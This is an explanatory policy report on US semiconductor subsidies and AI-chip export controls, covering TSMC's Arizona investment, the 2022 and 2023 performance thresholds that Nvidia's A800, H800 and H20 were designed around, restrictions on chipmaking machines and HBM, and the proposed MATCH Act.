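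Politicians also make the totals sound bigger than they are. At the December ceremony, Wei mentioned a $100 billion investment and Trump announced that TSMC's total had reached $365 billion. TSMC then clarified that the $100 billion was money it had announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion (Stein, 2026, *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History*).

### How much of this serves AI

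About 59% of the grant money that Commerce had awarded by January 2025 was for the most advanced processors, and about 20% was for the most advanced memory. AI needs both kinds of chips, but so do phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Apple expects TSMC's Arizona site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors from there, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. TSMC also makes processors for Nvidia's AI chips at the site, but there is no reliable public figure for their share of its output.

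Factories can switch between customers, so today's mix of customers matters less than total capacity. The largest designers' AI processors take up only about 12% of the world's advanced output, so America could make most of its own AI processors while making far less than half of the world's advanced chips.

Lutnick said at the ceremony that America had been making "less than 2%" of the cutting-edge chips it uses, and that this would rise to 40% and then 50%. He gave no dates in the remarks that Mint reported. The 2% figure covers all advanced chips, so it doesn't show what share of AI processors come from American factories.

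AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC still does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so an AI processor made in Arizona has to go to Taiwan to be finished. During a blockade of Taiwan, TSMC could still make AI processors in Arizona but couldn't finish them.

TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona, and Amkor's plant there should open in 2028. Intel already offers advanced packaging and could win some of this work, although moving a chip to a different packaging method takes redesign and testing. These plants would do more to secure America's AI chip supply than another processor factory of the same size, because packaging is the bottleneck for AI chips made in Arizona.

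American production of HBM is probably close to zero. SK Hynix and Samsung, which dominate the market, make their memory chips in Asia. Even if Micron made all of its HBM in the United States, which it doesn't, the American share would be under a fifth. SK Hynix received a CHIPS award for a plant in Indiana that will package HBM, but the memory chips would still come from South Korea. Micron's American factories could eventually raise American production, but its first New York plant isn't due to open until late 2030.

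### Private money is much larger

TSMC expects to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on factories and equipment worldwide in 2026. That is more than the $39 billion Congress set aside for factories, and nearly five times what Commerce had paid out by April 2026. TSMC raised this budget in July because of customer demand, including demand for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

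AI demand has also sped up construction in America. TSMC planned to open its second Arizona factory in 2026, then delayed it to 2028, partly because it didn't know how much federal money it would get. It later brought the date forward to 2027, and an executive gave AI demand as the reason.

The $265 billion for Arizona is more than four times TSMC's worldwide budget for this year, so the company will have to spread it over many years. It is also building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan. The Arizona site will reduce America's dependence on Taiwan, but Taiwan will remain the centre of TSMC's production for a long time.

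Public money matters more where private demand is weak. TSMC could pay for its Arizona factories from its own profits, and its customers want all the chips it can make. Intel had neither advantage in 2025. But Intel's delays in Ohio suggest that even a large grant can't make up for a lack of customers.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Other governments are also subsidizing domestic chip factories, with mixed results. The European Union's Chips Act, in force since 2023, aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, using €43 billion of public and private money. The European Commission forecasts a share of about 12%. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion to build two factories in Magdeburg, but Intel dropped the plan in 2025. Germany is also giving €5 billion to a factory that TSMC and three European partners are building in Dresden. It will make chips that European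 manufacturers need for cars and industrial machines, but it will add almost nothing to the supply of AI chips.

Japan has been more successful. It promised up to ¥1.2 trillion (roughly $8 billion) for two TSMC factories in Kumamoto. The first, finished in 2024, mainly makes image sensors and other less advanced chips. The second will be more useful for AI because TSMC now plans to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). Japan has also promised more than ¥1 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make 2-nanometre chips. This investment is much riskier because Rapidus has never made chips in large quantities.

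South Korea already has Samsung and SK Hynix, so its main aim is to keep their factories at home. It relies mostly on low-interest loans and tax credits. Since 2025, the credits have been worth 20% of what large companies invest. It is hard to tell how much difference this support makes, because both companies have strong reasons to expand while memory is in short supply.

### The case against the subsidies

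The most obvious problem is cost. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its chips, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. The Arizona business made a profit of only about $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, down 99% from the previous quarter, Taiwan News reported. By July 2026, Chen said the first factory was contributing to profits, and TSMC's overall margin of 67.7% leaves plenty of room to absorb the extra cost.

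Supporters can reply that the extra cost insures against losing Taiwan. This is a good argument for making chips outside Taiwan, but it is weaker for AI chips, because the new factories won't protect their supply until packaging and memory are in place too. America is already paying the extra cost, but that protection won't begin until around the end of the decade.

TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays at its first Arizona factory, and Micron needed an environmental review because it plans to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Congress has since exempted some projects from environmental review, but training workers takes longer. An industry forecast suggests that 67,000 of the new semiconductor jobs America creates between 2023 and 2030 will go unfilled. The government also caused some of the delay, because Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries held back projects while waiting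 for their federal awards.

Critics also ask whether companies would have built the factories anyway. TSMC chose Arizona in 2020, before the CHIPS Act, and has added $200 billion to its plans since the 2024 award without getting a larger grant, though it can claim the tax credit on much of the new spending. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Expected subsidies may therefore have prompted some of the construction that began before the money arrived.

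The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026) argues that the act was poorly designed to meet America's security needs. The article's $280 billion cost figure is misleading, because most of that total was for science and research programmes rather than chip factories. But its criticism of the design has some merit, because the shortage that helped get the act passed was mostly of older, cheaper chips, and only about 10% of the grant money went to making them. The act's emphasis on advanced chips looks better after ChatGPT than it did in 2022, but it leaves carmakers exposed to another shortage.

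Subsidies can also turn into a bidding war. China has been financing its chip industry since 2014, and the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea now all offer money to many of the same few companies. Some of this duplication is worthwhile, because an ally's factory is useful if an earthquake or a war stops production in Taiwan. Bidding between states in the same country is harder to defend. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax break would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there, according to The Korea Times. If Texas wins a factory that would otherwise go to Arizona, its taxpayers may gain jobs, but the country will not produce more chips.

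## How the rules decide which AI chips are restricted

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, decides which chips China can buy mainly by setting numerical performance limits. Sellers can check a chip's specifications against these limits, and they need an export licence if the chip reaches one.

Limiting chips by speed has a big advantage over limiting buyers, because the limit still applies when a shell company hides who the buyer is. Shell companies have bought Intel's processors for Chinese military supercomputers.

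Choosing the performance limit is hard because chips for AI, gaming and scientific computing do much the same arithmetic, with no obvious gap in speed between them. A high limit lets through chips that can train large models, while a low one blocks sales that have nothing to do with large models and costs chip companies revenue. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, argued in 2023 that overly broad controls encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023).

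BIS also needs a measure that any seller can calculate. It uses a chip's rated speed, which is the theoretical maximum with every circuit busy, and takes the highest figure the maker claims in a manual or brochure. Chips run slower than this in practice, and two with the same rating can perform very differently.

### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a threshold for computing performance and a threshold for the speed of its connections to other chips.

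The arithmetic score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the length gives about the same score for both. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

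The link limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting all data moving between the chip and other chips except data going to or from working memory. Fast links matter most for training large models.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its arithmetic score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. The chip can transfer 600 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between its chips, and another 64 over a standard computer connection. Its arithmetic score and total transfer rate were both just over the limits. BIS seems to have based the limits on the A100, which was Nvidia's best chip when officials were planning the rule.

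### How the A800 and H800 passed

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia only had to get under one of them. Getting the H100 under the arithmetic limit would have cut its rated speed by about 70%, whereas slowing the links hurt performance much less.

The A800 is an A100 with slower links. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 624 trillion operations a second as the A100, but only 400 gigabytes a second over NVLink. Adding 64 for the standard connection gives 464, well under the limit of 600. Nvidia likewise cut the H800's links to below 600 gigabytes a second, from just over 1,000 on the H100, but kept the H100's arithmetic score of 15,832, more than three times the limit for that score. It also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI rarely uses.

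Slowing the links between chips slows training by a smaller proportion. Suppose a cluster of A100s spends 80% of each training step on arithmetic and 20% on passing results between chips. Cutting link speed by a third makes the communication take 50% longer, so the whole step takes 10% longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips exchange data less often, or while they calculate.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did something like this. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe reports that it used a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work between them to make up for the slower links. Nvidia may also have helped. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that documents showed Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. MeriTalk reports that, according to Moolenaar,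 this helped DeepSeek get high performance from its H800s.

Chinese buyers obtained roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in about a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies on Epoch AI's estimates. Together, these chips provide about 155,000 H100 equivalents of computing power. That is about 50% more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, though many Chinese companies shared the chips.

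The 2022 test did not limit a chip's computing speed if its links to other chips were slow. Nvidia could legally have sold China a chip ten times as fast as the H100, as long as those links stayed below 600 gigabytes a second.

### The October 2023 test

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside its 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. It dropped link speed from the test, so slowing the links no longer helped. The new test uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

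TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

TPP is essentially the 2022 arithmetic score, which BIS defined more precisely after companies pointed out that they could calculate it in several ways. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Their data sheets already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip scores differently on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the higher score counts.

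BIS added density to the rules to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's processor into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, and a customer could buy four. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would be the same as the whole chip's. A maker can lower the density only by using more silicon for the same performance, which makes the chip more expensive. Adding cheaper, older silicon doesn't help, because only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

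The limits work together as follows for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free to sell | Free to sell | Free to sell | Free to sell |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free to sell | Free to sell | Notify BIS | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free to sell | Notify BIS | Notify BIS | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

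"Licence" in practice meant refusal, because BIS reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. "Notify BIS" means that the seller tells BIS before exporting and waits up to 25 days while officials decide whether to object.

The table shows that splitting chips can still get around the rule if the pieces are small enough. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583, just below the point where density starts to matter. But a customer would need ten of them to match one H100, each with its own memory, packaging and links, which would be clumsy and expensive.

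### Working through the H100, H800 and H20

Nvidia lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, which is called sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote on Nvidia's data sheet. BIS doesn't count the gain from sparsity, so it uses 1,979 trillion, and the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip's 16-bit speed gives the same TPP.

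The H100's processor covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Its TPP or its density alone is enough to require a licence. The H800 has essentially the same processor, with the same TPP and density, so it became restricted when the new rule took effect in November 2023.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new test. ChinaTalk's figures put it at 0.1496 H100e, which implies a rated speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, only 1.3% below 2,400. At that TPP, Nvidia would still have had to notify BIS if the chip's density were 3.2 or more, so the processor had to be larger than 740 square millimetres. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with a processor of the same size, so its density is about 2.9, low enough to avoid the notification requirement.

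| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 664 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 464 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 1,028 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | Under 600 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | Not needed | Free to sell | Free to sell |

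The density rule made the H20 wasteful, because Nvidia had to use about as much silicon as in an H100 for 15% of the H100's rated speed. The H20 was still very useful.

### Why the H20 is good at running models

The 2023 test doesn't count the speed of a chip's memory, and the 2022 test explicitly left it out. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 very fast memory without affecting its score.

A model made up of 70 billion numbers, each stored in one byte, fills 70 gigabytes. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the chip can do this at most 48 times a second. The arithmetic for each word takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each number in the model. The H100 could do that arithmetic about 14,000 times a second and the H20 about 2,100 times. When answering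 one user at a time, either chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, so the H100's faster arithmetic is almost useless.

In practice, companies answer many users at once, so one pass through the model's numbers serves all of them. This makes better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity, which favours the H100. Long questions also favour the H100, because a chip can process all the words of a question together. ChinaTalk still judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. The H20 is far weaker for training, where arithmetic capacity matters much more.

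In 2023, BIS was mainly trying to restrict chips for training, so it may have considered the H20 acceptable. But that reasoning assumes inference is less important than training, and OpenAI used half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. Fast inference also helps researchers build better models, because many training methods now have a model write large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones.

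### Problems with a fixed limit

Chipmakers can design products to fall just within any fixed limit. Nvidia legally did this for China under the 2022 test and again under the 2023 test. BIS could have added memory speed to the test in 2023, but Nvidia would then have looked for the best chip it could build under three limits instead of two. Each added limit makes the best legal chip worse, but it also complicates the rule and increases the risk of restricting chips that BIS isn't concerned about.

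To avoid restricting ordinary products, BIS exempts chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres, provided their TPP is below 4,800. Chips of this kind with a higher TPP can go to China if the seller notifies BIS first. Two chips with identical performance can therefore face different rules depending on how their makers market them. BIS wasn't fully satisfied with this approach and asked companies for a more precise way to exclude chips that aren't useful for training large models.

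A limit on each chip also doesn't cap how many a country can buy. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington began requiring licences for them in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Even measured by rated arithmetic, which understates the H20, they add up to about 224,000 H100e, more than all the A800s and H800s. The stricter test made each chip much weaker, but buyers compensated by ordering far more over a somewhat longer period.

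Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the H20 with Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip on sale in the United States in their data. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 5.16 times its TPP per dollar. A Chinese company with enough money, electricity and engineers could therefore close much of the gap by buying more chips, though it would have to connect them all.

Under a fixed limit, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy widens each year without any new rule, because American chips keep improving. Supporters of denial should like this effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 2023 limits, which the January 2025 rule kept, hold exports to a level that Nvidia's best chips had passed by 2020. The gap shrinks to 3.54 times if China can buy the H200, which the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow.

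The limit can stop denying China anything even while China's gap with America widens. If Chinese companies learn to make chips as good as the best ones America allows them to buy, the limit mainly costs American companies sales. Officials therefore have to decide whether to compare an exported chip with the best American chips or the best Chinese ones.

Lutnick and Moolenaar disagreed about which chips to compare the H20 with. In July 2025, Lutnick defended selling it by calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, while Moolenaar replied that the key issue was how it compared with Chinese chips, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. His committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies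 were mass-producing, especially in memory.

Moolenaar chose the better comparison, but his committee overstated the H20's lead. ChinaTalk's figures put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.77 H100e, five times the H20's rated arithmetic performance. The H20 clearly led in memory, and probably in software and reliability, since ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips deliver their promised performance. The H20 was therefore better than Chinese chips for some work and worse for other work.

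### A limit that moves with China's chips

Moolenaar proposed replacing the fixed limit with one that depends on what China can make. In a July letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he called for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above the level of current Chinese chips. In a second letter in August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he set out the details and called the idea a rolling technical threshold.

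Under Moolenaar's plan, American companies could sell chips to China only if they were at most marginally better than the best chip China can produce in commercially useful numbers. BIS would reset the limit using a yearly assessment from the intelligence agencies and would compare chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory speed. The plan would also cap China's total compute, counting both Chinese-made chips and American imports, at 10% of America's. Moolenaar wanted the same limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

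The main argument for basing the limit on Chinese chips is that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips without getting much that they couldn't get at home. Moolenaar argued against a limit based on American chips because "fourth best" gets better whenever Nvidia releases something new. If the rules allow chips half as fast as the best American ones, the limit doubles whenever the best chips double in speed, even if Chinese chipmakers have made no progress. Counting memory speed would also close the loophole that allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China.

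Moolenaar wrote that BIS already uses all four measures, but they would need more work than that suggests. The 2023 chip test uses only TPP and density. The memory measure in the later rules covers memory chips sold on their own, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. BIS would also have to decide how to treat chips like the H20, which is ahead of Huawei's chip on memory but behind it on arithmetic. Requiring a chip to pass on every measure would be the safest way to deny China advanced chips, but it might leave American companies with nothing Chinese customers want to buy.

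BIS would also need good information about Chinese production, and estimates differ. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that China has acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's two main AI chips since the start of 2024. These figures cover different periods, and ChinaTalk's may include processors that Huawei got from abroad. But BIS would have to settle such differences every year, and chip companies and China hawks would both lobby over the answer.

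A yearly change would also be awkward for chip designers, who need to know the limit long before a product goes on sale. Moolenaar argued that his plan would give companies more clarity, which is plausible only if BIS published a predictable method. Fixed limits haven't offered much certainty either, since the rules for Nvidia's China chips changed in 2023 and again in 2025.

A more serious objection is that a limit on chip quality doesn't address what may be China's biggest problem, the number of chips it can make. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's 910C, so the H200 might come close to meeting Moolenaar's standard. But they put the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited numbers of slightly better chips, Chinese companies would gain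 far more compute than they could get from chips they made themselves.

Moolenaar proposed the 10% cap to address this danger, which he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". His plan would therefore rely mostly on the cap to limit China's compute, and the cap's effect depends heavily on what BIS counts. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, including smuggled and rented chips, which would put it over the cap and stop all new sales. Moolenaar's total leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it would allow more sales. If BIS measured compute by rated arithmetic speed, a million H20s would count as only 150,000 H100e, and China could build a lot of inference capacity before it reached the cap.

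## Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory

Performance limits on exported chips don't affect the chips China makes for itself. If Chinese factories could buy the same machines as TSMC, Huawei could in time replace every chip Nvidia can't legally sell in China. The United States has therefore restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and since December 2024 it has also restricted exports of the memory that AI chips need.

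Refusing to sell chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect than refusing to sell chips. A company that can't buy chips has less computing power than it wanted right away. A factory that can't buy a new machine still has its old ones, and it would have needed months to install the new one and make good chips with it. But the effect lasts longer, because a machine can make chips for a decade or more, while a chip adds only its own computing power.

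Restrictions on machines also depend more on allies than restrictions on chips do. The leading AI chip designers are American, but the most important machines are Dutch, and Japanese companies compete with American ones for many of the rest. If the United States acts alone, Chinese factories can still get machines from foreign rivals, and American companies lose the sales.

### The machines that matter

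A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a thin film, uses light to print a pattern on top, and cuts away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection machines check for faults before the factory adds more layers. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

Five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking machines, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which used sales data the companies had handed over:

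| Machine | What it does | Main sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with a thin film | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern with light | ASML (Netherlands), with about 83% of the market |
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the film | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | Measures the result and finds faults | KLA and Applied Materials (US) |

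The five companies sold China $38 billion of machines and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their total revenue. The committee didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law. Sales grew while the rules got stricter, partly because the countrywide restrictions covered only the most advanced machines.

### How older machines make finer chips

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

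Line width = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory prepares the exposure, and can't go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and most have an aperture of 0.33. With k at 0.3, an immersion machine can print lines about 43 nanometres wide and an EUV machine can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

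ASML's machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss supplies. ASML told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Zeiss as a supplier.

The names of chip generations no longer match any measurement on the chip. On an early 7-nanometre chip, the narrowest wires are about 20 nanometres wide, so an EUV machine can print them in one exposure. An immersion machine can print every second wire in one exposure and the remaining wires in another, a technique called multipatterning. For a 5-nanometre chip, whose narrowest wires are about 14 nanometres wide, an immersion machine needs three or four exposures.

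TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, and SMIC later did the same. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the phone the most dramatic sign that American officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits, since the 2022 rules aimed to stop China at 14 nanometres.

The phone was weaker evidence about AI chips. Every extra exposure is another chance for a speck of dust or a misaligned pattern to ruin the chip. Engineers often estimate the share of good chips as e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The example below compares a phone processor of one square centimetre with an AI processor of eight, about the size of the H100's:

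| Defects per square centimetre | Good phone processors | Good AI processors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

Chipmakers salvage many faulty AI processors by disabling the defective parts, so they discard fewer than they would otherwise. But a factory that can profitably make phone chips by multipatterning may still lose too many AI chips to defects.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

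Under the October 2022 rule, American companies needed a licence to send anyone in China machines useful only for making advanced chips. Many other machines can make both older and advanced chips, and BIS restricted those only when they were going to a factory that made advanced chips.

The second restriction was the strictest part of the rule on paper, but it relied on the seller knowing what the factory made. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, people in the industry said that SMIC, Huawei and others kept getting American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. The research firm SemiAnalysis noted that most machines for 7-nanometre chips can plausibly make 28-nanometre ones too, so it is hard to disprove a buyer's false claim to be making the older chips. In one case, an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced SMIC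 factory and an older one next door, so a machine sold legally to the older factory could be used on advanced chips.

The rule also did not cover machines that American companies built abroad, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling or servicing them. Several companies expanded their foreign factories. The Congressional Research Service reports that since 2022 the Justice Department has been investigating whether Applied Materials sold equipment to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary.

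In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch cabinet had told the lower house of parliament in March that national and international security required wider controls, and from September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i immersion machine or anything newer.

ASML's slightly older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, can also do multipatterning, but the Dutch rule didn't cover them. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over their export to advanced Chinese factories, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024. Other Chinese factories could still buy the machines, and the House committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024.

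The Dutch and American systems also differ in whom they restrict. Dutch ministers told the lower house of parliament in 2024 that their measures apply to products, not to companies. A Dutch company could therefore sell a Chinese chipmaker on the American Entity List any machine the Dutch rules don't cover. The House committee found that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' revenue from restricted Chinese companies rose substantially as Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers.

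In December 2024, BIS tried to close many of these gaps. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including several that CSIS links to Huawei, and told sellers not to supply factories physically connected to an advanced one. It also restricted more of the machines needed for multipatterning.

The biggest change extended the foreign direct product rule to any chipmaking machine containing a chip made with American equipment. CSIS notes that this could cover every chipmaking machine in the world, even one that a Chinese company builds using only Chinese chips. BIS can't enforce the rule inside China, so it mostly affects companies in friendly countries, which have more to lose from American penalties.

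BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. ASML and Tokyo Electron follow their own governments' rules when they ship from home, but American rules apply when they ship from a non-exempt country such as Singapore. South Korea isn't exempt, but CSIS suggests that its government may not mind, because China has less reason to punish South Korea if Washington forces Korean companies to refuse a sale.

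Important gaps remained. Many Chinese factories could still get older immersion machines. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), was still not on the Entity List in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that CXMT had recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the 2022 limits.

The controls also left a gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American companies may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even machines they can no longer sell there. Factories run these machines around the clock, with the makers' engineers on site to adjust them and replace worn parts. This servicing keeps the machines that China bought before a ban useful for longer.

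### Why memory became the scarce part

HBM can be the most expensive part of an AI chip. According to CSIS, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that it accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Before December 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM with few restrictions. Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung.

The December 2024 rule requires a licence to sell advanced HBM to anyone in China, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it operates. BIS said it would normally refuse these licences. Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply because they make their memory with American machines.

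BIS scores HBM by dividing its speed in gigabytes a second by its area in square millimetres, and bans anything above 3.3. A typical stack of HBM2, introduced in 2016, delivers about 256 gigabytes a second from 92 square millimetres, scoring 2.8. A later version, HBM2E, delivers about 460 from 110 square millimetres, scoring 4.2. Chinese companies can still buy HBM2, but they must buy it directly and may not use it for AI.

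HBM became scarce because China had no replacement for it. SMIC could make AI processors at high cost, but CSIS reported that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even HBM2E, when the leading AI chips already used HBM3. The December rule restricted the machines that make the vertical connections through a stack of memory chips, making it harder for these manufacturers to catch up.

Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, uses two processors and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had two million processors but only four million stacks, it could finish only 500,000 chips, and making more processors wouldn't help. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Beijing was pressing Washington in 2025 to relax the HBM rules, which suggests the rules were causing real difficulty.

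The restriction probably took time to work. BIS makes rules slowly, so buyers can learn that one is coming and stockpile. Chinese companies could also get HBM3 by buying Nvidia's H20, which needed no licence until April 2025.

### The processors TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei also had more processors than the rules should have allowed. TSMC had stopped working for the company in 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had received the orders through intermediaries. It informed the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

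Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that Huawei had all of them. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 770,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's rating of 0.77 each. All the A800s, H800s and H20s that China bought legally total about 380,000 H100e. Some of Huawei's processors would fail during packaging, and the rest would need eight million stacks of memory. Even so, Huawei's acquisition of these processors may have been the largest single failure of the chip restrictions.

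Reuters reported that the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales.

Since January 2025, BIS has also required foundries to assume that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or newer process is a restricted AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. One kind of evidence is that BIS has approved the chip's designer. Another is confirmation, from the foundry or a packaging company BIS trusts, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, while the processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion.

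A rule based on a chip's size is a better safeguard than asking customers what their chips are for, because a designer can lie more easily about a chip's purpose. The rule also burdens Chinese companies that design harmless chips, since they may have to move their packaging abroad. It can't constrain SMIC, which already faces American restrictions and has much less to lose than TSMC by ignoring them.

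### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would turn many existing rules on chipmaking machines into law, so a president couldn't drop them in a trade deal, and would press allies to adopt the same rules.

*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, describes the House version, which would ban sales of immersion machines to all of China, including those for older chips. It would also restrict all factories belonging to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC, along with their subsidiaries, so new affiliates would be covered even if they were not on a list. An amendment later dropped a second ban, on etching machines that work at very low temperatures, according to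 Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

The bill would give allies 150 days to match the American rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply those rules to their companies, although the government could take longer on national security grounds. Washington has strong leverage over ASML, which gets many of its light sources from Cymer, its California subsidiary.

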